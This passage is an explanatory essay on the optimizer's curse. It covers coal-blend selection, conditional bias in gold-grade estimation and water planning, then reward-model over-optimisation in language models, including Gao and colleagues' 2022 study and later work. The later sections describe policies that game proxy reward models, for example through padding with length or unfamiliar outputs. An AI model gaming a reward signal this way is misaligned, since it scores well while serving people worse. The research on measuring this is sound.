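Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured the same loss in a more general form in *Inference conditional on selection*. They simulated choosing the highest of several noisy readings and checked how often an ordinary 90% confidence interval contained the chosen option's true value. It did so 89% of the time when one option was clearly best, 78% when the differences were moderate and less than 1% when all options were equally good. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual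 estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) describes the same effect in a constraint, where options with underestimated costs are more likely to pass a budget test based on those estimates.

Compliance is higher when the piles differ in true ash content. If that content varies around 14% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the usual margin gives about 88% compliance.

A margin proportional to the standard error removes the plain program's bias towards badly sampled piles. The pile with a standard error of 1.5 points now carries a penalty of 2.47 points, against 0.82 for the others, and is chosen about 8% of the time, down from 37% under the plain program. Overall compliance is still 77%, because each pile has the same 5% chance of looking better than it is after its margin is applied.

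### Mixtures as extra candidates

The full chance constraint, with the square root, does worse than the simple version because it favours mixtures by giving them a smaller margin. Suppose the measurements of two piles are both 1.3 standard errors too low. Neither pile would cause a breach by itself, since 1.3 is less than 1.645. The estimate for an equal mixture is too low by the same amount, but its standard error is smaller by a factor of √2, so the error is 1.84 of the mixture's standard errors. The program selects the mixture, and the blend breaks the limit.

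With five identical piles, the blend complies only if the squares of the favourable errors, each measured in standard errors, sum to no more than 1.645², which has about a 65% chance of happening. Many of the additional breaches are small. In the two-pile example, the blend would contain 11.53% ash. But a program that can choose any mixture has far more than five candidates.

### Shrinking the readings

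The buyer can instead shrink each reading toward the average before running the program. This requires knowing the reliability λ, but the buyer can estimate the average from the readings. For N piles whose readings have variance s², each shrunken estimate has a standard error of √(λσ² + (1−λ)²s²/N), which replaces σ in the safety margin.

If the buyer knows that the five piles are alike, λ is 0 and every estimate becomes the average of the five readings. This average has a standard error of 0.22 points, so the margin falls to 0.37. The blend costs $93.13 on average and complies 95% of the time, because lucky readings no longer affect which piles the buyer chooses. If the piles differ with a standard deviation of one point, λ is 0.8 and the margin is 0.75. The blend again complies 95% of the time, averaged over many sets of piles. This also holds for mixtures if the margin allows for the error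 that the estimates share because they all use the same average.

λ is hard to determine. A buyer who assumes 0.8 when the piles are identical gets about 83% compliance. Five readings are too few to show whether the piles differ, because even when the piles are identical, about 41% of the time the readings will vary more than the buyer would expect from sampling error. Records of earlier deliveries would help the buyer estimate λ. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar weakness in simulations based on data about American neighbourhoods. Shrinkage towards a normal prior reduced the overestimation of the neighbourhoods that looked best for economic mobility but did not eliminate it.

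### Widening the margin

A buyer who knows nothing about the spread can widen the margin to allow for the number of candidates. For 95% compliance with five piles, each pile must have a 98.98% chance (0.95^(1/5)) of staying within its margin. That requires a z of 2.32 and a margin of 1.16 points. The blend then costs $93.45 on average, 52 cents more than with the usual margin.

The margin grows slowly with the number of piles, to 1.54 points for fifty and 1.94 for a thousand. Kim and Jang prove a related guarantee without assuming normal errors, and the number of samples it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the buyer must count every candidate, including mixtures. If the program can mix the five piles freely under the full constraint, a z of 2.32 gives only 88% compliance, and 95% requires a z of about 2.74.

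Widening the margin does not correct the estimate. The reading is still 0.58 points too low on average, so the margin has to cover that bias as well as ordinary error. This can make the margin larger than necessary. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated a choice among 100 equal options and found that even the narrowest valid interval centred on the winner's estimate was wider on average than one that corrected for the selection.

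The guarantee also holds only on average across good and bad choices. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case in which one option was four standard errors better than the rest, and widened 90% intervals to account for the number of options. The intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong option had won. A coal buyer who has picked the wrong pile is therefore more likely to have an interval that misses the pile's true value.

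### Sampling again

With a fresh sample, the buyer needs neither a prior nor a count of the candidates. The buyer can load the blend that the plain program recommends, sample it, and add clean coal until the new reading plus its margin is within the limit. The error in the new reading is independent of the choice of pile, so this restores at least 95% compliance, even if the program chose among mixtures.

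Remixing can be expensive. At ISO's default precision, the blend's reading has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the reading must be 10.68% or less to pass. Diluting the plain program's blend that far reduces the share of cheap coal from 44% to about 26% and raises the cost to $94.89. The buyer also needs somewhere to remix the coal.

Sampling the chosen pile again before loading is cheaper. The pile makes up about a third of the blend, so an error of 0.5 points in its reading changes the blend's ash by only 0.16 points. A sample of the blend would need at least nine separate analyses to be as precise, by ISO's formula. With the new reading and the usual margin, compliance is 95% and the blend costs $93.78, the same as for a pile chosen in advance. But a second sample of the pile would miss errors in the clean coal and the loading, which a test of the loaded blend would catch.

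The table compares the methods for five identical piles and for piles that differ with a standard deviation of one point. Costs are per tonne at the average readings and exclude sampling and remixing. Each method except the last uses a single cheap pile or treats identical piles as interchangeable.

| Method | Cost, identical piles | Compliance | Cost, differing piles | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
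| Usual margin | $92.93 | 77% | $91.48 | 88% |
| Shrinkage with the right λ | $93.13 | 95% | $91.92 | 95% |
| Margin widened for five piles | $93.45 | 95% | $92.23 | 97% |
| New sample of the chosen pile | $93.78 | 95% | $92.07 | 95% |
| New sample of the loaded blend | $94.89 | 95% | $93.24 | 96% |

If the buyer knows λ, shrinkage gives the cheapest blend that reaches 95%. Otherwise, widening the margin costs less than resampling the pile when the piles are identical, and more when they differ. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, likewise found that no single correction was best in all their simulated experiments comparing several treatments. When the treatments were similar, the best way to estimate the winner's value with little bias was to choose the winner on one part of the data and estimate its value on another. When the treatments differed greatly, it was best to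 leave the estimate uncorrected.

A coal buyer could split the data in the same way if each pile's reading averages two separately analysed sub-lots. The buyer would use one result to choose a pile and the other to decide how much of it to use. This needs no extra sampling, but each result has a standard error of 0.71 points instead of 0.5. If the piles were identical, the blend would cost $94.19, which is more than it would cost with a widened margin.

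A new reading is an independent check only if the buyer accepts the result. If the buyer rejects a pile because its second sample is disappointing, and keeps moving to the next pile until one tests well, the choice again favours lucky readings. Contracts can make the final test binding. *Coal blending-With acceptance sampling* (1991) models a blend that may be penalised or rejected on the basis of a sample. It combines an integer program with simulations of the random outcomes to find an acceptable balance of cost and risk.

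## Measured shortfalls in mining and water planning

Gold mines test for the optimizer's curse as part of their normal work. They estimate the grade of a block of ore (its gold content per tonne), decide whether to mine it, and then find out what it contained.

### Krige's gold blocks

On the Witwatersrand in South Africa, mines valued a block from samples taken in the tunnels around its edge. In 1951 Danie Krige compared such valuations with the grades found later. The mines had consistently overvalued the blocks they listed as high-grade and undervalued the ones they listed as low-grade.

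Krige's explanation was statistical. Gold is spread so unevenly that a few samples can misrepresent a block, so samples tend to overstate the gold in blocks near the top of the list and understate it in blocks near the bottom. Biased sampling or gold lost in handling would not produce this pattern, because either would shift the results for rich and poor blocks in the same direction.

Krige's remedy was regression, in which an engineer plots the grades found by mining against the listed grades, fits a straight line, and uses it to correct the listed grades of blocks not yet mined. *Regression revisited (again)* (2015) traces how South African engineers came to call the pattern the "regression effect", and how the technique became the basis of an early form of kriging, named after Krige.

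If Z is the true grade and Z* the estimate, the slope of the line is:

b = Cov(Z, Z*)/Var(Z*)

In the stockpile model, the covariance is τ² and the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², so b equals the reliability λ and Krige's correction is shrinkage.

Miners extract only the blocks whose estimated grade exceeds a cut-off, below which the ore isn't worth processing. When they mine the blocks estimated to be rich, they discover that the estimates were too high. Blocks wrongly estimated to be below the cut-off stay in the ground, so nobody records the loss.

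### Conditional bias

Mining engineers now call the effect conditional bias. Rossi and Badenhorst (2021), in *Conditional bias in resource estimation*, define it as a difference between an estimate and the average true grade of the blocks given that estimate. Estimates can be right on average over a whole deposit and still be conditionally biased. Rossi and Badenhorst consider some conditional bias unavoidable in any resource estimate.

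McLennan and Deutsch, in *Conditional Bias of Geostatistical Simulation for Estimation of Recoverable Reserves*, measured the shortfall in a synthetic deposit whose true grades they knew. The deposit was a cube 120 metres on a side with an average grade of 1. They took 216 samples on a 20-metre grid and used kriging to estimate the grades of blocks 10 metres on a side, once with at most 4 nearby samples per block and once with at most 24. The first two columns of the table give their results. The correlations follow from those figures, and the last column also assumes that grades are normally distributed, which is a rough approximation for these skewed data.

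| Block grades | Variance | Slope (b) | Correlation with true grade | Blocks above a grade of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.52 | – | – | 8.3% |
| Estimated from up to 4 samples | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 8.9% |
| Estimated from up to 24 samples | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.3% |

With 4 samples, a block estimated at one unit above the average is only about half a unit above it. Suppose a mine works every block whose estimate exceeds 2. On the same assumption of normality, the blocks chosen using 4 samples have an estimated average grade of 2.34 but an actual average of 1.71, which is below the cut-off. With 24 samples, the estimated average is 2.16 and the actual average is 2.02.

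Surprisingly, the correlations show that using six times as many samples barely improved the ability to tell rich blocks from poor ones. The extra samples mainly pulled the estimates towards the average, much as shrinkage would have done.

### When smoother estimates mislead

Because of that pull, the 24-sample estimates vary much less than the true grades do, so they put far too few blocks above a high cut-off. The 4-sample estimates get the number of rich blocks nearly right but are often wrong about which blocks are rich.

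Engineers disagree about which error to accept. Krige and some colleagues held that a mine should never use conditionally biased estimates. Others deliberately use fewer samples per block, so that the estimates vary as much as the real grades and the total amount of ore is estimated correctly.

Nowak and Leuangthong (2017), in *Conditional Bias in Kriging*, argue for keeping conditional bias when forecasting how much metal a deposit will yield. They simulated detailed grades for part of a gold deposit in British Columbia that had been explored with more than 500 real drill holes. They then sampled the simulated deposit with 156 simulated holes, typical of an early-stage project, and estimated block grades using either 4 to 12 or 24 to 64 samples per block. At high cut-offs, the smoother estimates from 24 to 64 samples understated the metal by as much as 70–80%, and the more biased estimates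 from 4 to 12 samples by 50–60%. With 281 holes, these errors fell to 30–50% and 20–30%, respectively. Below a cut-off near the average grade, the number of samples per block made no appreciable difference to the metal forecast.

These results come from one simulated deposit, and the preferred method still missed half the metal when drilling was sparse. Both sets of estimates also understated the total, which is the opposite of the optimizer's curse, because they smoothed the grades too much to show all the rich blocks. A block that did stand out could still be worse than its estimate.

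The two sides are partly answering different questions. In a 2007 mailing-list reply headed *Kriging variance, lagrangian multiplier*, Ed Isaaks wrote that conditionally unbiased estimates are desirable for selecting ore at the time of mining, but that conditional bias is irrelevant to planning models. Nowak and Leuangthong similarly argue that, because miners use later, closely spaced drilling to decide what to dig, an early model should predict what they will recover once they have that information. The optimizer's curse applies to the estimates used to choose which blocks to dig. It also applies to a coal buyer's readings, because the program uses them to choose the piles.

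McLennan and Deutsch think a mine can avoid both errors by simulating the deposit many times. Each simulation matches the samples but fills the gaps between them differently. For each block, the engineer records how often the simulated grade exceeds the cut-off and the average grade in those simulations. In their test, with 100 simulations and cut-offs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the predicted probabilities closely matched the true proportions. They acknowledge that the test was favourable, because the true grades came from the same kind of statistical model as the simulations. A real mine has to estimate that model from its samples, just as a buyer who shrinks readings has to estimate λ.

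### The proof for planning models

Water planners decide how much water to store, release or send to each user, rather than which blocks to mine. Hobbs and Hepenstal (1989), in *Is Optimization Optimistically Biased?*, showed that the curse applies to these plans too. They illustrated it with Monte Carlo simulations of two water problems, drawing random errors many times and solving the problem again for each draw. Such simulations estimate the effect of errors of a given size in planners' data, but they don't measure how far any real water system has fallen short of its plan.

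The proof is brief. Let x be a plan, c the true benefit of each unit of each activity, and ĉ an unbiased estimate of c. The planner chooses x to maximise ĉ·x within known limits. Let x* be the plan that is truly best. The planner's program considers x* along with every other permitted plan, so whatever the errors turn out to be:

max ĉ·x ≥ ĉ·x*

The average of ĉ·x* is c·x*, because ĉ is unbiased. Averaging both sides therefore gives:

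E[max ĉ·x] ≥ c·x* = max c·x

On average, the program reports a benefit at least as large as the best plan could deliver. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum of several linear functions is convex in their coefficients.

The plan the program picks may also be worse than x*, so the shortfall has two parts. *The Optimizer's Windfall* (2026) states as an identity that the optimism equals the bias in the reported optimum plus the expected regret, where regret is the value lost by choosing a plan other than the best.

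A constructed example shows both parts of the shortfall. A water authority can send 100 million cubic metres to either of two farming districts. A cubic metre is worth 50 cents in one district and 40 cents in the other, but the authority has only estimates of these values, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 10 cents. Its program sends all the water to the district with the higher estimate, which is the right one 76% of the time. The program's estimated benefit averages $52.0 million. The best plan would deliver $50 million, and the chosen plans deliver an average of $47.6 million. Of the $4.4 million shortfall between estimated and delivered benefit, $2.0 million is bias in the reported optimum and $2.4 million is regret.

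If neither district can take more than 60 million cubic metres, the program allocates 60 million to the district with the higher estimate and 40 million to the other. The plan's predicted value then averages $46.4 million and its actual value $45.5 million, so the shortfall falls to $0.9 million although the estimates are no better than before. It falls because each district gets at least 40 million cubic metres whatever the estimates are, and only the allocation of the remaining 20 million depends on them. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* makes the general point that judging a data-driven plan requires examining how the fitted model interacts with the optimisation, as well as how well it fits.

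### Errors in the limits

Hobbs and Hepenstal's result assumes that errors in the constraints matter little, because the proof requires x* to be among the plans the program allows. If the program's limits are wrong, they may exclude the best plan or allow impossible ones.

Errors in a limit can even make the reported optimum too low on average. Suppose a reservoir will supply 80 million cubic metres. The first 80 million are worth $1 each to a city, and any more would be worth 50 cents each to farmers. The planner knows these values but has only an unbiased supply forecast, which is equally likely to be 60 million or 100 million. The program reports $60 million in the first case and $90 million in the second, so the average is $75 million, which is $5 million below the true optimum. In the second case, however, the plan allocates farmers 20 million cubic metres that the reservoir won't supply.

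Coal blending often does not meet the condition. When a program minimises cost, its objective contains prices, which the buyer usually knows from suppliers' quotes. The uncertain ash readings are in a constraint that often binds.

The optimism then affects both quality and cost. In the earlier example with five identical cheap piles, the blend exceeded the ash limit, and its reported cost was $1.27 a tonne too low for coal of the promised quality. A buyer who checks only the invoice will miss the error until someone tests the delivered coal. The error can then cost money, since World Coal's *Avoiding surprises in coal testing* warns of large penalties when a shipment deviates from its contract.

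### Evidence from delivered coal

Coal often turns out worse than planned, but the published accounts give reasons other than selection. Claassen's *Yield improvement at a mid-sized coal mine in the Witbank coalfields* describes a South African mine whose product yield, the share of mined material that becomes saleable coal after washing, was 30–40% lower than predicted. Claassen attributed the gap mainly to wrong geological predictions, waste rock mixed in with the coal, the texture of the ore, and material too close to coal in density for the washing plant to separate cleanly. If the mine chose areas for their high predicted yields, the optimizer's curse could explain some of the error in the geological predictions, but the other causes would have lowered the yield however the mine chose its areas.

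India's Central Electricity Authority found in 2006 that the coal reaching the country's thermal power stations differed greatly from the coal their designers had assumed, according to *Importance of coal quality from mine to power stations* (Kahraman, 2019). Many stations received coal with more ash and less heat, which made boilers less efficient and wore out their tubes. This gap is weak evidence of the optimizer's curse, because a boiler's design coal is an engineering specification rather than the best of several noisy readings.

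Other work concerns variation in coal quality, which can be for better or worse. *Online quality control of a coal blending yard* (2017) reports that the quality of blended coal may still vary strongly at yards with automatic samplers, partly because laboratory results arrive two to 24 hours late and blending continues in the meantime. *Planning for reliable coal quality delivery considering geological variability*, a case study of a Polish lignite deposit, covers how far the heating value of the mined coal could stray from its target under different mine designs. Neither examines whether the coal that a program selects is worse on average than its readings indicate.

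None of these studies isolates the selection effect. A reconciliation of optimised coal blends that does so is hard to find, though coal companies may hold suitable records. A fairly simple experiment could separate the causes. Before blending, a crew would sample every pile twice, independently and by the same method, and the program would use only the first reading of each pile.

Selection would make the difference between a pile's two readings depend on whether the program chose that pile. With five identical piles and a standard error of 0.5 points, the chosen pile would average 0.58 points more ash on the second reading than on the first, and the other four would average 0.15 points less. A sampling bias shared by both rounds would cancel out of this comparison, but the crew could check for it separately by testing some piles with a more reliable method. Contamination and handling losses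 happen after the second reading, so they would appear as a difference between that reading and the delivered coal.

We could learn almost nothing from one shipment, because the second reading is as noisy as the first. If the piles' true ash content varied with a standard deviation of one point, the expected gap between the chosen pile's two readings would be 0.26 points. Detecting that gap with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 50 separate choices among five piles.

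## OpenAI's 2022 experiment on reward-model over-optimisation

Published accounts of coal blending lack a second, independent measurement of the piles that a program chose. A second measurement is easy to get for language models, because a computer can score the same response with two reward models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used this in 2022 to measure over-optimisation more systematically than anyone had before. Their models, relatives of GPT-3, are small and old by the standards of 2026, but later papers still use the study's curves and terms.

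### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues' gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions.

A policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and held back the rest for testing. They then optimised against the proxies using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

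The labels contained no noise, since the response with the higher gold reward was always marked as preferred. The proxies erred mainly because they had too few comparisons or parameters to reproduce the gold model's scoring, whereas a coal reading errs because a crew happens to scoop up unusual lumps.

Training a reward model on comparisons determines only the differences between its scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the starting policy's responses averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of one. Before any selection, each proxy's average score therefore matched the gold average, just as unbiased ash readings are right on average over all the piles.

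One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, and its gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

### The fitted curves

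On average, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. To describe this, Gao and colleagues let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rise, and β controls how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, not by deriving them from a theory.

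The best-of-n curve is a parabola, αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks. The table gives the height of the peak and the point where the gold reward returns to its starting value. The values for reinforcement learning follow in the same way from that curve's slope, α − β − β·log d.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
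| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the formula because the alternatives either predicted the later part of the runs less well or needed an extra coefficient.

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.15 in the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 responses. The chosen response there is 0.6 standard deviations better than an average one. The gain is still 0.40 standard deviations with 60,000 responses, and does not reach zero until there are about 24 million.

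Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it, although increasing n sixtyfold only raised d from 2.4 to 3.2.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" doesn't say whether the gold reward ever ended below its starting value. By the paper's formula, the response with the highest proxy reward out of 60,000 would have a lower gold reward than one picked at random only if the gold reward had peaked at a sample of about 32 responses or fewer.

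### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and a weaker decline. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, only β changed, while α stayed nearly constant. A developer could therefore test a few small proxies and predict how much gold reward a larger one would yield.

More training data also helped, though less regularly, and Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a law that includes the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas training once on 8,000 raised it substantially. Similarly, in coal sampling, analysing the same powder four times cannot correct for an unrepresentative scoop.

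Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which surveys how such problems change with scale, notes that this result rests on only two policy sizes.

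Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold-reward curves look similar when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping the training early did. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

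### Testing the curse

The optimizer's curse predicts that the chosen option will be worse than its estimate. The experiment matched this prediction, since proxy scores that were right on average before selection were too high for the responses that selection favoured.

The size of this shortfall is harder to interpret because, after the experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its scores matched the gold model's preferences as closely as possible on held-out comparisons. If a proxy's errors were only noise, this rescaling would act much like shrinkage and remove a good part of the shortfall. The remaining shortfall may therefore be due more to other causes.

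The shortfall should also grow with the amount of selection and with the noise. As selection continued, the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d while the gold reward levelled off and then fell, so the shortfall did grow. Weaker proxies, with fewer parameters or less data, also led to lower gold rewards and steeper declines, as the curse would suggest.

The experiment contradicted the prediction that true value never turns down. With independent normal noise, the expected gold reward follows the same shrinkage formula as an ash reading, so it rises whenever the proxy reward does. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for other noise distributions if the noise stays within a narrow range. In the best-of-n curve, β would then be zero and α would be about √(2λ), or 1 when the reliability λ is 0.5.

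Best-of-n makes it easier to see what went wrong, because all n responses come from the same unchanged policy and the pool doesn't get worse as n grows. The score is also the objective rather than a limit, which avoids the problem with the coal blends, where the program used an apparent improvement to add more cheap coal. If responses with higher proxy scores were always at least as good on average, increasing n could never lower average quality. The decline therefore means that, for at least some prompts, responses with the highest proxy scores were worse on average than those that scored slightly lower.

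Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse best-of-n in a similar way. In their analysis, as n grows, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They say best-of-n suffers from the "winner's curse", another name for the optimizer's curse, and use the term for the fall as well as the overestimate. With normal, independent errors, the curse produces only the overestimate. This leaves open whether independent errors of some other kind could also produce the fall.

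### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which selection favours noise in the proxy. They attribute β mostly to the extremal form, in which selection reaches responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, β falls as proxies get larger because larger proxies handle unfamiliar responses better.

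Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose that in the training comparisons the longer answer is always the better one, so the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data. At some point extra length stops helping, but the proxy score keeps rising with length. Gao and colleagues add that in other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

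Length can also mislead a proxy when answers are within the range of lengths it was trained on. Informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may reward length itself, and selection then favours padding. Gao and colleagues class this as the causal kind of Goodhart's law and expect its effect on their curves to resemble that of noise. If so, α reflects this effect as well as noise.

Gao and colleagues did not measure the effect of noise separately from the effect of unfamiliar responses. Doing so would require changing one while holding the other fixed, and a change in the proxy's size or training data can alter both. In a forum post about the experiment, they describe the links to Goodhart's law as "initial correspondences". One of them agreed in the discussion that some selection on noise can be cleanly separated out but that "the rest is a bit blurry".

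The curve can also bend without any unfamiliar responses. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proves that slight optimisation of a fixed score changes true quality by approximately A√K + B·K, where K is the KL divergence. This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. A depends on how closely score and quality vary together. B is zero if the two are jointly normal, but it can be negative because quality levels off among high-scoring responses. A positive β therefore does not by itself show that the proxy failed on unfamiliar responses, though levelling off would not explain an actual fall in quality.

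Choi and colleagues tested their formula on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. It predicted the change in human ratings better than a formula without B. They tested it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, less than the 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two responses, so their results don't cover the region where a peak might occur.

### Human judges and answer keys

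A gold standard that is itself a model can be wrong. In the riddle example, the response with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 described a pothole. The gold model gave it a score of 0.55, higher than its score for the sponge answer.

Gao and colleagues name two limitations of this kind. Reward models may make similar mistakes, and the gap between proxy and gold scores doesn't reveal mistakes the two models share, just as weighing a sample twice on a biased laboratory balance doesn't reveal the bias. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A third problem, which may work in the opposite direction, is that the gold model was also trained on a limited set of comparisons. It may therefore misjudge the strange responses that heavy optimisation produces, and part of the measured decline could be its own error.

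Experiments with human judges suggest that the decline is real. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising against a reward model to different degrees. Labellers then compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. A reward model from the same project was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

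*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that when crowdworkers supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, their ratings rose and then fell as the model was optimised further against the reward model. The same pattern appeared with simulated annotators, which were language models whose preferences were deliberately made inconsistent, partly by reversing a quarter of the labels at random. When a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator did both the training comparisons and the judging, the decline did not appear in the range tested. A human label disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for the GPT-4 annotator.

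These results make it harder to separate the effects of noise from those of unfamiliar responses. In the coal model, noise slows the rise in true value but cannot reverse it, whereas here noisier labels seem to have caused a reversal. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, whose errors need not resemble the random errors in the labels. But label noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' labels had none and the gold reward still fell.

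*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used questions with known answers, so it needed no judges. A small Llama model generated up to 512 responses to each question, and a reward model picked one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 responses. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder mathematics and from 17.3% to 1.7% on difficult reasoning tasks. The reward model was trained on general preferences rather than answer keys, so some of the decline may reflect a difference between what people tend to like and what is correct.

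Yu and colleagues believe that unfamiliar responses are the cause. As a remedy, they subtracted a penalty from the score of any response that looked unlike the policy's usual output. This raised accuracy on the school problems at 512 responses from 71.5% to 81.1%. The result fits the extremal explanation but isn't conclusive, because the penalty without any reward score reached 80.3%, and one of their examples suggests that the penalty favours answers in the required format.

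### Methods without a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference comparisons. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known such method, training makes each preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using the starting policy as the baseline. A response's implicit reward is then a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy.

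Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and set seven limits on how far the policy could move. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with looser limits often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest models declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

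The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. A parabola in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The choice between those two formulas may therefore be weak evidence about the underlying cause.

Length played a part here too, explaining more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in those with tighter limits on movement. Yet when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length during training, over-optimisation continued and may even have got worse, so a policy can evidently exploit other features as well.

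They attribute this to the finite set of comparisons, which leaves the reward of most responses undetermined. Suppose the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one ranking response A above response B and the other ranking B above A. A policy that divides its probability equally between A and B satisfies DPO's objective, but so does a policy that puts all its probability on a third response, C, which nobody has compared with anything. In small simulations, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences missing from the data. Coal sampling has no direct equivalent, because an unsampled pile has no reading and the program cannot choose it.

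*RePO* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall with newer models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Its training method uses no separate reward model and discards comparisons the policy has already learned well enough. Moderate filtering improved win rates, but heavier filtering lowered them.

### Replications with newer models

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) repeats the best-of-n experiment on Gemma models with up to 405 responses. Of the three types of proxy compared, the standard one chose responses with the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. Those gold scores clearly fell short, but a comparison between proxies doesn't show whether the gold score started to decline as the number of responses increased.

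Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, come closer to repeating the original design. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, labelled story pairs for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge then compared new pairs of stories throughout the policy's training. In one run, the policy's gold rating, on an Elo scale like those used to rank chess players, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. In other runs it declined only slightly. Larger judges generally produced better policies, as in the 2022 results.

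Policy size had a different effect. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the gold rating peaked after about 130 training steps for the 8-billion-parameter policy, after about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of the run for the smaller policies. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so they don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, but they suggest that larger policies can exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner.

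Raychev and colleagues are cautious about their gold model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage began with the same line, which the gold model evidently did not penalise. Judges that answered without reasoning usually produced policies with higher gold ratings than judges that reasoned first. But when a different model compared the stories in two of these settings, it preferred those from policies trained with non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

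The experiment also showed that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one judge at several stages of its training. A copy that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of ordinary story pairs produced a better policy than a later copy that agreed on 82.3%. A coal buyer choosing among piles with equally precise readings always gets better coal on average when those readings are more reliable, but a more accurate learned judge need not produce a better policy, because its accuracy on ordinary pairs may not carry over to the stories that optimisation produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that training results depend above all on the proxy's accuracy among the best responses, which are rare in an ordinary test set.

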